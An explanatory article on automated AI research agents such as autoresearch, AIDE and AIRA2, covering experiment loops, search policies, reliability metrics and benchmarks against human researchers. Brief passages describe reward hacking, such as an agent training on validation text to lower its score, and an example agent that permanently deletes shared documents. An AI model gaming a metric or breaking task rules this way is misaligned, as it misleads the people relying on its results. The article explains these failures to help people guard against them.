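# Automated AI research systems: how they run experiments, improve themselves and fail

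## What an automated research system consists of, and what reliability means

An automated AI research system is software in which a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to generate text, does machine-learning research. The model proposes an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and reports the results. Machine learning suits this because the whole experiment runs on a computer. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, is limited to machine learning for that reason. Some systems also try to improve their own code.

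### The parts of an experiment

An experiment starts with a model, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training code feeds the model examples from a body of data and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the model's output closer to the right one. The experiment ends by measuring how well the trained model performs. For a language model, the usual measure is validation loss, the average of −log p over text not used in training, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right fragment, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

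The number means little on its own, so researchers compare it with a baseline, the existing method or score that a new result must beat. They also have to allow for luck. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so the same code ends at a slightly different loss with another seed. If the old method's loss varies by 0.01 across five seeds, a 0.003 improvement on one seed is not enough to show that a new method is better.

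Validation data also becomes less reliable the more often it is used to choose between changes. Someone who tries two hundred changes and keeps those that lower the validation loss will keep some that only happen to suit the validation text. The remedy is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks that the experimenter, human or machine, never sees while working and that are reserved for the final evaluation.

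### The agent and the program around it

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives text describing the situation and responds with an action, such as editing a file or running a program. Ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the action and returns the output to the model as new text, and the model then chooses its next action. The scaffold also supplies the tools, memory, instructions and limits.

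*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a fairly simple scaffold. One agent generated ideas by combining two input papers. Another turned each idea into a plan, with step-by-step tasks and precautions against known failures, and saved it in files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to execute on cloud computers. The agents could write files and search the internet. Each idea had its own repository, a folder of code and notes that served as both workspace and memory. People decided to stop most of the failed experiments, so the agent for revising plans seldom ran.

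The scaffold has to manage memory because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run exceeds that limit, many scaffolds use context compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, that instruction no longer constrains the agent.

### One short run

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher tells an agent to lower the validation loss of a small language model. Each training run may last up to ten minutes, and the agent may edit the training code but not the file that computes the loss. The researcher has already run the baseline with three seeds and got losses of 3.276, 3.280 and 3.285.

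The agent reads the code and finds that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, stays constant throughout. It edits a few lines to make the rate fall towards the end, runs the training program, and reads the log. The loss is 3.262, which is lower than the baseline's best seed by more than the whole spread between seeds, so the agent keeps the change and writes a note: "learning rate decays over last third of training, 3.262, kept; next, try larger batches." The larger batches give 3.291, so the agent restores the previous version and notes that too. A third change gives 3.259. Under the rule "keep whatever lowers the loss", the agent would keep this change, although a difference of 0.003 is well within the variation between seeds. A more careful agent would repeat the run with other seeds first.

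The run also has a search policy and an evaluator. The search policy is the rule for choosing which earlier attempt to build on next; here, the agent always continues from the best version so far. The evaluator is the program or person that grades a result, and it should be separate from the agent that produced the result. If the researcher had given the training code access to the validation text, the agent could have trained on that text, and the validation loss would have dropped steeply without the model getting any better at predicting new text. Reward hacking means raising the measured score in this way, without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

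### Three kinds of system

The invented run is a scored task, meaning that a program can grade the result against a fixed measure. Much research instead deals with open research questions, such as why a training method works on one kind of data and fails on another. A person has to judge the answers to these questions because no program can grade them well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the research question from an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade what the agent produces.

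Some systems search for changes that improve a score, so they work only on tasks that have one. In autoresearch, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits a training program to lower one number. Other systems carry a question through to a paper. The AI Scientist, the subject of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates ideas, runs experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. Such systems can produce many papers. FARS, a system from the company Analemma, reportedly produced over 100 for $104,000, or roughly $1,000 each (*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, 2026). Reviewers still have to judge whether the papers are correct and worth reading.

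A self-modifying agent changes its own scaffold, instructions or weights and keeps the change for later work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, builds up an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The boundaries between types of system are not strict, since the Darwin Gödel Machine decides which agents to keep by their scores on programming tests. Self-modification does not by itself amount to recursive self-improvement, in which improved AI systems help improve the next ones, round after round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that repeated optimisation alone does not establish it. An agent can lower a model's loss two hundred times without getting any better at improving models.

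Well before language-model agents, programs ran experiments to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) cites work from 2011 and 2012 on Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate which settings are worth trying next, and work from 2018 and 2019 on searching over network designs. In both cases a person defines beforehand everything that may vary. An agent that edits code can change the loss function, the treatment of the data and the training schedule together, including in ways nobody listed. Going by the works that *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) cites, paper-writing systems date from 2024 and agents that iterate under an explicit metric from about 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine circulated as a preprint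 in 2025.

It is unclear whether the extra freedom improves results. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) compared methods on nine objectives and found that TPE, a classical search method, did substantially worse than every harness that used a language model. But in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), classical search matched or beat autoresearch on three of four tabular datasets when each method had 50 trials. On the fourth, autoresearch scored 31,265 and classical search 31,361 ± 356 (lower is better), a lead far smaller than the spread. Autoresearch was also run only once per dataset, because a run cost 20 to 50 dollars. A hybrid in which the agent only proposed components for the model, rather than editing it end to end, did better than classical search on all four datasets.

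### Why an average is not enough

Two hypothetical agents each attempt the same ten tasks five times. Agent A solves six of the tasks every time and fails the other four every time. Agent B solves each task in three of the five runs. Both have an average success rate of 60 percent. Someone who knows A's record can give it the six tasks it solves and do the other four themselves. They can't divide the tasks this way with B, because it may fail any of them on any run.

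Which agent is more useful depends on whether anyone can easily check the results. If a program can grade them, B is better, because running it five times and keeping a run that passed solves all ten tasks. This mostly doesn't work for open research questions, since nobody can tell at a glance which of five plausible reports is sound.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton, February 2026) tries to measure what the average leaves out. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet carry over to agents, because nobody has fixed what counts as a failure or which demands an agent will face. They instead looked for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process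 control, and used them to define four dimensions of reliability, divided into twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. The final version of the study scores the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Agent A scores 1 on every task and agent B scores 0.04. The February version used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task unless its runs all succeeded or all failed, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Three more metrics compare runs by the types of action taken, the order of those actions, and the time and money spent.

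Robustness is how steady performance stays when conditions change in ways that should not matter. It has three metrics, one each for tool failures, changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and rewordings of the instruction. Each metric is accuracy under the disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Calibration measures whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, so that tasks given 80 percent confidence succeed about 80 percent of the time. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to recheck. A third metric, the Brier score, penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

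Safety here refers only to how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how bad the consequences are. One metric is the share of tasks without a violation, and the other is the severity of the worst violation in the remaining tasks. Two file-management agents may each complete 80 percent of their tasks but differ in safety, because one occasionally misnames a folder while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents.

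### What the measurements found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of scored tasks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, each with one correct answer. τ-bench simulates customer service; the study used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also had a language model reword each instruction five times, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20 percent, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished. A language model judged rule violations.

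Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Consistency also varied with the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page lists the model's consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

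Reliability scores can stay flat even when agents solve far more tasks every time, because the metrics are meant to separate reliability from ability. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. In the table on Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, the weakest agent answers 12.9 percent of the questions correctly and scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, which no agent in the table exceeds. Another agent, with 25.7 percent accuracy, has an overall reliability of 0.82, against 0.84 for one with 79.2 percent accuracy. The flat score still shows that run-to-run variation and misplaced confidence do not automatically shrink as accuracy rises.

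Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that this holds for an agent that never errs, but reply that current agents are far from that point. They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Neither benchmark contains machine-learning research, so applying their findings to research agents means inferring from other kinds of work. The findings also need adjusting for research agents, because consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is a poor source of ideas. A research agent can likewise reasonably propose a different change on each run, but whenever it reads the same training log, it should reach the same conclusion about whether the training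 succeeded.

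## Running a search against a score

All the systems in this section work on scored tasks. Whatever the task, the person who sets up the search takes roughly these steps, in this order:

1. Freeze the evaluator. Put the scoring code and the validation data where the agent cannot change them, which rules out the simplest form of reward hacking.
2. Limit which files the agent may edit. With only one or two files open to it, a reader can see what each change did, and undoing a change is easy.
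3. Fix a time budget per trial, where a trial is one edit followed by one run. Otherwise the agent can lower the loss just by training for longer.
4. Run the unchanged code under the same limits and record its score as the baseline.
5. Start the loop, in which the agent proposes a change, runs it, compares the score with the best so far, and keeps or reverts the change.

### The loop in autoresearch

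Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. Only three of its files matter. `prepare.py` supplies the data, computes the score and stays fixed. `train.py` contains the model and training code, and is the only file the agent edits. `program.md` contains a person's instructions in plain English. As techntrek (2026) explains, the agent may not install new packages, but it can change anything inside `train.py`, including the number of layers, the learning rate schedule and the optimizer (the rule for turning errors into weight updates).

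Every training run stops after five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation. This makes trials comparable even when the agent has made the model much larger or smaller. It also means the score rewards speed, because a change that makes each training step faster lets the model train on more text in the same five minutes. However, adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that the agent tunes the code to the graphics processor (GPU) it runs on, so the results may not carry over to another machine.

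The score is validation bits per byte, the sum of −log₂ p over the validation text divided by the text's length in bytes. For example, a loss of 3 per word fragment is 3/ln 2 ≈ 4.33 bits, which is 0.96 bits per byte if fragments average 4.5 bytes. Dividing by bytes allows models with different vocabularies to be compared. Loss per fragment is not comparable between them, because a model with longer fragments makes fewer but harder predictions.

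Following the description by Data Science Dojo, the loop looks like this in pseudocode:

```
best_code  = train.py as supplied
best_score = run(best_code, 5 minutes)       # the baseline
write best_score to the log

repeat until the session ends:
    agent reads program.md, best_code and the log
    new_code = agent's edit of train.py
    score, memory = run(new_code, 5 minutes)
    if score < best_score:                   # lower is better
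        best_code, best_score = new_code, score
    else:
        restore best_code
    write the change, score and memory to the log
```

Git, a version-control program, saves changes to the code and restores earlier versions. Its history also serves as the agent's memory, as Schmid describes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*.

An eight-hour night has 480 minutes, enough for 480/5 = 96 trials if each takes only its five minutes of training. Start-up, compilation and the agent's text generation also take time. If they add one minute per trial, the total falls to 80, and if they add two, it falls to 68. The usual figure of "around 100 overnight" is therefore close to the upper limit.

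In one early session the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or 2.8 percent. In Karpathy's best-known run, which was longer, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on his code for training small language models and found 20 improvements, just under 3 percent of the attempts, Fortune (2026) reports. (At five minutes each, 700 consecutive trials would take 58 hours, so the run either lasted somewhat longer than two days or did not use exactly these settings.) The agent worked on a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the improvements added up and also helped a 24-layer model, cutting the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This 11 percent reduction is better evidence of improvement than the score, because the agent had not tuned the larger model.

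Critics compared this to ordinary hyperparameter search. Karpathy later described a second round that cut the time to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project. Some of the changes that helped added new components to the network rather than adjusting its settings.

### Operators and search policies

Autoresearch always edits its best version so far, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves even though a very different version would do better. For example, a new optimizer might beat the old one only with a lower learning rate. If the agent swaps the optimizer alone, it gets a worse score and restores the old code. It may never try the two changes together.

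There are two ways to make the search less narrow, and Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, keep them apart. One is to change the search policy. The other is to change the operators, the kinds of work the agent can do on a version once the policy has chosen it. Four operators produce new code:

- Draft writes a complete solution from scratch.
- Debug takes a version that crashed, along with its error message, and repairs it.
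- Improve makes one measurable change to a working version.
- Combine, which Toledo and colleagues call crossover, merges useful parts of two versions.

A fifth operator, memory, selects what the model gets to read about earlier attempts before it does any of these.

AIDE, an agent from the company Weco, uses every operator except combine. It stores its scripts in a tree, with each script linked to the one it came from. It writes several drafts and then repeatedly improves the highest-scoring script, going back to repair scripts that crashed. People often describe AIDE as tree search, but as Toledo and colleagues point out, its policy is greedy, because among working scripts it always picks the best. (AIDE² applies an experiment loop to an agent's own tools and instructions.)

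A small invented tree makes the difference between policies easier to see. Higher scores are better here. The agent has written two drafts, A and B, and has improved A twice:

```
start
├── A    0.60
│   ├── A1   0.66
│   └── A2   0.72
└── B    0.58
```

Under a greedy policy, the agent works on A2 next because its score of 0.72 is the highest. The agent never returns to B while A2 is in the tree, because B scored only 0.58.

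Monte Carlo tree search adds a bonus for branches that have had little attention. Starting at the top, the agent moves to the child v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c · √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

and repeats this until it reaches a version with no children. Q(v) is the average score in the branch that starts at v, N(v) is the number of scored versions in that branch, and N(u) is the number below the parent u. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts. Toledo and colleagues mostly used 0.25. Branch A has an average of 0.66 over three versions, so its value is 0.66 + 0.25·√(ln 4/3) ≈ 0.83. Branch B has a single version and gets 0.58 + 0.25·√(ln 4) ≈ 0.87. The agent therefore works on B, despite its lower score. If the result, B1, scores only 0.50, the value of branch B drops to 0.76 while branch A rises to 0.84, and the agent goes back to A and on to A2. With c = 0 there is no bonus and it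 would have chosen A2 from the start.

An evolutionary policy keeps a population of versions and picks parents at random, favouring those with higher scores. The agent improves the chosen parent or combines it with another, and the new version replaces the worst in the population. In the simplest form, which Toledo and colleagues used, the chance of selection is proportional to the score. A2 then has a 28 percent chance and B has 23 percent, so the choice is nearly even. (Toledo and colleagues first rescaled the scores by the lowest and highest seen so far, which widens such differences.) *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks instead of scores. The best of N versions gets weight N^(1/T), the next gets (N − 1)^(1/T), and so on down to 1. With the paper's setting of T = 0.2, the four weights are 1024, 243, 32 and 1, which gives A2 a 79 percent chance and B less than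 0.1 percent. An evolutionary search with a low T can thus be almost as greedy as autoresearch.

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, runs an evolutionary search over programs, using a language model to propose the changes. It divides its population into "islands" that develop separately and keeps the best program of each kind as well as the best overall, so that one early success does not take over the population. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists it among the scored systems, with reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

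### Changing one part at a time

Toledo and colleagues used MLE-bench to test which of these choices matter. The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent wins a medal if its result on held-out data would have placed high enough on the competition's leaderboard. The researchers used the "lite" selection of 22 competitions and allowed 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. Most runs used the language model DeepSeek R1.

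| Operators | Search policy | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE's | Greedy | 39.6% |
| AIDE's | Monte Carlo or evolutionary | No gain over greedy |
| Improved set | Greedy | 45.5% |
| Improved set | Monte Carlo | 47.7% |

About six of the eight points came from the operators and two from the policy. The new operators mainly changed what the model read. When improving a version, the model saw only the other improvements tried on that version, which made repeats less likely. When debugging, it saw the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it would not undo and redo the same fix. The model was also told to try simple solutions first and more elaborate ones later, and encouraged to reason at greater length, which doubled the amount of text it produced. Part of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each step.

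Published systems are harder to compare because their scores also depend on the software environment. Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model in their own environment and got a medal rate of 45.9 percent, while others had reported 35.2 percent for the same agent and model. Moving the agent to better infrastructure had a larger effect than changing both its operators and its policy.

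*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents using the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor and experiment runner, so the agents differed only in how they came up with ideas, chose what to try next and learned from earlier trials. The 18 tasks came from areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning, and each started from an established baseline in public research code. Each agent did three runs of 100 trials on every task. The score is the improvement on a held-out test, as a share of the range between the worst and best possible values.

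| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Tree search from the most promising version | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Greedy, with several drafts and repairs | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve, a public system modelled on AlphaEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | Separate lines of work that share nothing | 0.132 |
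| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

The simplest agent nearly tied with the most complicated. The gaps further down the table are less reliable than they look, since two of the 18 tasks account for about 80 percent of the difference between autoresearch and AIRA. But AIRA also did worst in a count of head-to-head wins, where no single task can dominate the result. Zou and colleagues had removed each agent's own editor and other auxiliary parts, so the agents might rank differently in their original form.

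They attribute the tie to differences between tasks in how often a small change helps. When improvements are common, a greedy agent collects them one after another, while a broader search spends trials on branches it didn't need. The greedy agent gets stuck when improvements are rare. Autoresearch ranked first on the tasks with frequent improvements and sixth on the rest. To test the idea, Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts out greedy and, after a run of trials without progress, switches permanently to working on several of its best versions in turn. It averaged 0.208, ahead of all six. The lead is small, though, and they tested the agent on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

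Exploring a wider range of solutions did not seem to help in the larger study, although *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, found that agents that explored more diverse solutions did better. In the larger study, the number of distinct families of solutions had no association with the final result (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Agents did slightly better if they moved far from the baseline in a few consistent directions, but these correlations were also weak, at 0.12 for distance and −0.14 for how scattered the search was. Early progress was a much stronger predictor, though partly by definition, since an early gain still counts at the end.

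### When the validation score misleads

To measure how much agents lose by relying on validation scores, Toledo and colleagues let them use test scores instead in some experiments. Agents that searched as usual but picked their final version by test score won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often. Using test scores throughout the search gave no further gain for tree search and evolutionary search, but it raised the total gain for greedy agents to 15 to 17 points. Most of the loss therefore came at the last step, when the agent had already written a better version but submitted another.

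In runs of several days, the test performance of the agent using Monte Carlo search began to decline after about 50 hours, while its validation score kept rising. The greedy agent with the improved operators peaked later, at a medal rate of about 53 percent, and then also declined. Toledo and colleagues attributed these declines to overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted their solutions to chance features of the validation data.

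Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same people, reached a different conclusion a year later. In the earlier set-up, each solution split the data into training and validation sets and reported its own score. Scores could therefore come from different data and different code, and a poor solution could rank first because of a lucky split or a bug. In one case, a bug produced a perfect validation score that no correctly scored solution could beat.

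AIRA2 divides the data once, before the search starts. The agent trains on 80 percent. A separate program scores every solution on another 10 percent, whose answers the agent never sees, and this score guides the search. The last 10 percent serves only to choose the final version. With the old evaluation, AIRA2's average percentile on the leaderboards of 30 Kaggle competitions was 57th after 24 hours and 56th after 72 hours. With the new evaluation, it was 72nd after 24 hours and 76th after 72 hours.

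To find out whether noise or overfitting had caused the decline, the team compared choosing the final version by the 10 percent of the data that guided the agent's search with choosing it by the unseen 10 percent. If the agent had been overfitting to the search data, choosing by that data should have given worse and worse results over time. Instead the results kept improving, and choosing by the unseen data was hardly any better. This is good evidence that inconsistent scoring caused most of the earlier decline, at least for runs of this length. The team expects that real overfitting could still appear with more computation. It also doubts the earlier finding that better search policies do not help with AIDE's operators, because a policy can't do much with unreliable scores. *ScienceFlow* (2026), an August paper on a newer agent, repeats that finding without this caveat, and nobody seems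 to have rerun the original comparison with consistent scoring.

Autoresearch already scores every version with the same code on the same text, so it avoids the worst of this noise. But it has no second set of data for choosing the final version, so a user would have to add one.

### Several agents at once

With one GPU, an agent can run only one trial at a time. AI Paper Delta's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* summarises an experiment in which Claude Code ran the autoresearch loop on 16 GPUs and completed 910 trials in eight hours, more than nine times as many as a single GPU allows. Validation loss fell by 2.87 percent, only slightly more than the 2.8 percent in the session described earlier, though the two may not have started from the same code.

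AIRA2 makes a more careful comparison. Eight agents, each with its own GPU, take versions from a shared database, work on them and put the results back. As soon as one agent finishes, the system uses the rank formula to select a new parent for it, without waiting for the others. The figures below are leaderboard percentiles with Google's Gemini 3.0 model, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

| Set-up | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
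|---|---|---|
| Eight agents that build on shared results | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents that always start from scratch | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One agent that builds on its own results | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Without shared results, eight agents did about as well as one agent, but got there sooner. However, the agents that started from scratch had no record of their own results or each other's, so the comparison does not show how well eight separate searches would have done if each had built on its own past work.

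Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the percentile P that N agents reach in t hours:

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), with g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, the formula comes close to the measured values. Researchers can use it to decide how to allocate a fixed amount of GPU time. For 72 GPU-hours, it gives 68 for eight agents running nine hours and 63 for one agent running three days, so parallel agents would do somewhat better and finish much sooner. The constants hold only for this system and model, and the team had to refit two of the three for Gemini 3.1.

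### MLE-bench results in 2026

The broadest recent comparison is also in *AIRA2*, from spring 2026. It covers 30 MLE-bench competitions, most of them of medium difficulty, so its medal rates are not comparable with the 47.7 percent on the easier lite set. These are results after 24 hours:

| System | Leaderboard percentile | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 | 81.5 | 72.2% | 41.1% |
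| CobraAgent | 72.7 | 78.9% | 16.7% |
| MARS+ | 69.9 | 64.4% | 24.4% |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | 69.6 | 61.1% | 36.7% |
| AIRA-dojo, the system of Toledo and colleagues | 39.5 | 25.8% | 8.8% |

Which system leads depends on the measure. CobraAgent won medals most often, but AIRA2 won far more golds and had the higher average. After 72 hours, AIRA2 reached a percentile of 83.1 and a medal rate of 76.7 percent. It used eight GPUs while the others used one or two, but unlike them, it gave up 20 percent of the training data for its evaluation.

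Better language models account for a good part of the progress. AIRA2 gained almost 10 percentile points at 24 hours when only the model changed, from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1. But a newer model does not help every agent that much. *MARS* (2026) reran AIDE on a selection of MLE-bench competitions, and AIDE's medal rate rose from 15.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17.8 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, while the share of runs that produced a valid submission fell from 69 to 56 percent. Models released since then would probably raise the figures in the table again.

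All MLE-bench figures may be too high as a measure of research ability, because the competitions are old and public. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have read about the same or similar tasks in training.

### Fitting the search to the task

The time each trial takes limits the choice of search policy more than anything else. *AIRA2* estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time can test between one and 20 versions a day on the heavier MLE-bench competitions. Toledo and colleagues set their tree search to create five new versions each time it expanded a branch, so 20 trials would allow only four expansions, too few to learn much about which branch is better. With so few trials, it makes more sense to write two or three different drafts and then improve the best. An agent that can run several hundred short trials can use some of them on branches that may not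 lead to a better score.

Noise is a particular problem for a greedy agent. If one version gets a lucky score, the agent has to beat that score from then on, and it may reject real improvements that fall just short. A single lucky score does less damage in tree search, which relies on averages over whole branches, and in evolutionary search, which keeps other versions as parents. Repeating trials helps under any policy. Running each trial with three seeds would reduce the random variation in the average by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7, but a night of 96 runs would then test only 32 different changes. Repeating only the changes that appear to help takes far fewer runs. In Karpathy's run, two extra runs for each of the 20 improvements would have added 40 runs to 700.

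Nobody knows in advance how many local optima a task has, which is a reason to start with the greedy loop and broaden the search when it stalls. A search can be broadened without a new policy. In Karpathy's second round, the instruction about where to look for ideas changed, but the loop apparently stayed the same.

Whatever the policy, a second validation set is a sensible precaution against overfitting in a run of hundreds of trials. The agent uses it only once, to choose between its best few versions. This leaves less data for training, and on a small dataset that loss can outweigh the benefit.

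## How agents compare with human researchers on scored tasks

The MLE-bench medals already compare agents with people, but only loosely, because the human competitors used their own hardware and worked to other deadlines.

A fair comparison gives agents and human researchers the same starting code, time and computers, and scores their results on a held-out test. The solution must also be absent from the model's training data, since otherwise the agent may only recall an answer that the people had to find. The number of attempts matters too, because an agent that submits 150 solutions and reports the best has an advantage over a person who submits one, even if its average solution is no better. Studies differ mainly in which of these conditions they relax.

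### Experts and agents with equal hours

In 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran one of the most closely matched comparisons of people and agents. Their benchmark, *RE-Bench*, has seven research engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster or training GPT-2 to answer questions. People and agents got the same starting solution, the same machine with one to six GPUs, and the same way to score their progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82 percent of the attempts and matched or beat a strong solution that the researchers had prepared in 24 percent.

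Which side won depended on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The 32 hours were the sum of several attempts by different people, and only the best attempt counted, so the last row partly measures how much people differ from one another.

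The agents, which used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted new solutions over ten times faster than the experts. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and on the GPU program both models beat all nine experts who tried it. Making many quick attempts, a few of which succeed, works well in two hours, but with more time the experts kept improving and the agents gained much less.

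Both models are long out of date. Later studies used other tasks, so progress since then is hard to measure on one scale, but several show what newer agents do with extra time.

### Published methods as the human side

Paying experts is expensive, so many researchers compare agents with published work instead. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five papers that won distinctions at 2025 conferences. The team removed the new method from each paper's code but left the data, baselines and evaluation scripts. The agent has to devise its own method, and the paper's result serves as the human score. Using recent papers made it less likely that the model had already seen the published method. The team also checked that restoring the missing method reproduced the published scores, with small deviations.

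An agent using GPT-5 made three runs on each of the five tasks, with one GPU and up to 24 hours per run. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5 percent. The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to another dataset, and the agent produced valid results for 26.5 percent of them on average. Yet the successful run also beat the method in the paper its task came from, which was from a leading machine-learning conference.

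In three attempts at each task, the agent beat the published method on one task and failed to beat the baselines on the other four. Progress levelled off after about nine hours. The agent was overconfident in weak hypotheses, managed its time and parallel experiments badly, and reached the model's input limit. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. These models have since had several successors. The comparison also favours the human researchers, who presumably spent much longer than a day on each paper.

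An agent can improve its score without finding a better method, by tuning the settings or making the model larger. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, designed to separate tuning from invention. In each task, the agent may edit only one component, such as the optimizer or the loss function. Settings that all methods share, such as the batch size, stay within fixed ranges, and a program rejects models that exceed a size limit. The editable part has to be just large enough to hold every strong known method. The researchers checked this by rebuilding each of those methods within the editable part and requiring it to reach its published performance.

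The agent sees at least three human baselines in full, including the best that the researchers could reproduce. Recalling a known method is therefore unlikely to be enough to win. The worst baseline gets a score of 0 and the best gets 0.5. For a measure without an upper limit, a result x scores

2/(1 + e^(−(x − w)/λ)) − 1, with λ = (b − w)/ln 3,

where w is the worst baseline and b the best. A method that improves on w by twice as much as b does scores 0.8. Each method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean across them. A method that scores 0.8 in two settings and 0 in a third therefore gets 0.

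Lyu and colleagues tested five models on the full set, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None came close to reliably beating the human methods, and all were better at tuning methods than at inventing them. Giving the agents more search, computation or background material did not close the gap. Human experts who read the submissions found few new mechanisms, and those were often weakly justified. The agents had trouble choosing experiments that would show that an idea works beyond the setting in which they found it.

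### Agents that train other models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it, training it further to follow instructions and solve problems. PostTrainBench gives an agent a model that has completed only the first stage, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to post-train it. The agent chooses its own data and methods, but it may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). The human baseline is the official post-trained version that the model's developer released.

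These are average scores on general reasoning tests as of 31 May 2026, from Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*:

| Who did the post-training | Average |
|---|---|
| The model's developer | 44.8% |
| GLM-4.7 with a system called ANDES | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with a longer input limit | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% |

The ANDES entry is labeled "Ours", so its developers apparently supplied the figures. GLM-4.7 with only the scaffold scored about 20 percent, so most of ANDES's lead came from the rest of the system.

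Two newer models may have scored higher. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* page listed MiniMax M3 at 37.1 percent in June 2026, and AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) page listed Kimi K3 at 36.6 percent on 20 August. Neither figure belongs in the table, because each site lists only one model and doesn't explain where the score came from, and the averages may cover different tests.

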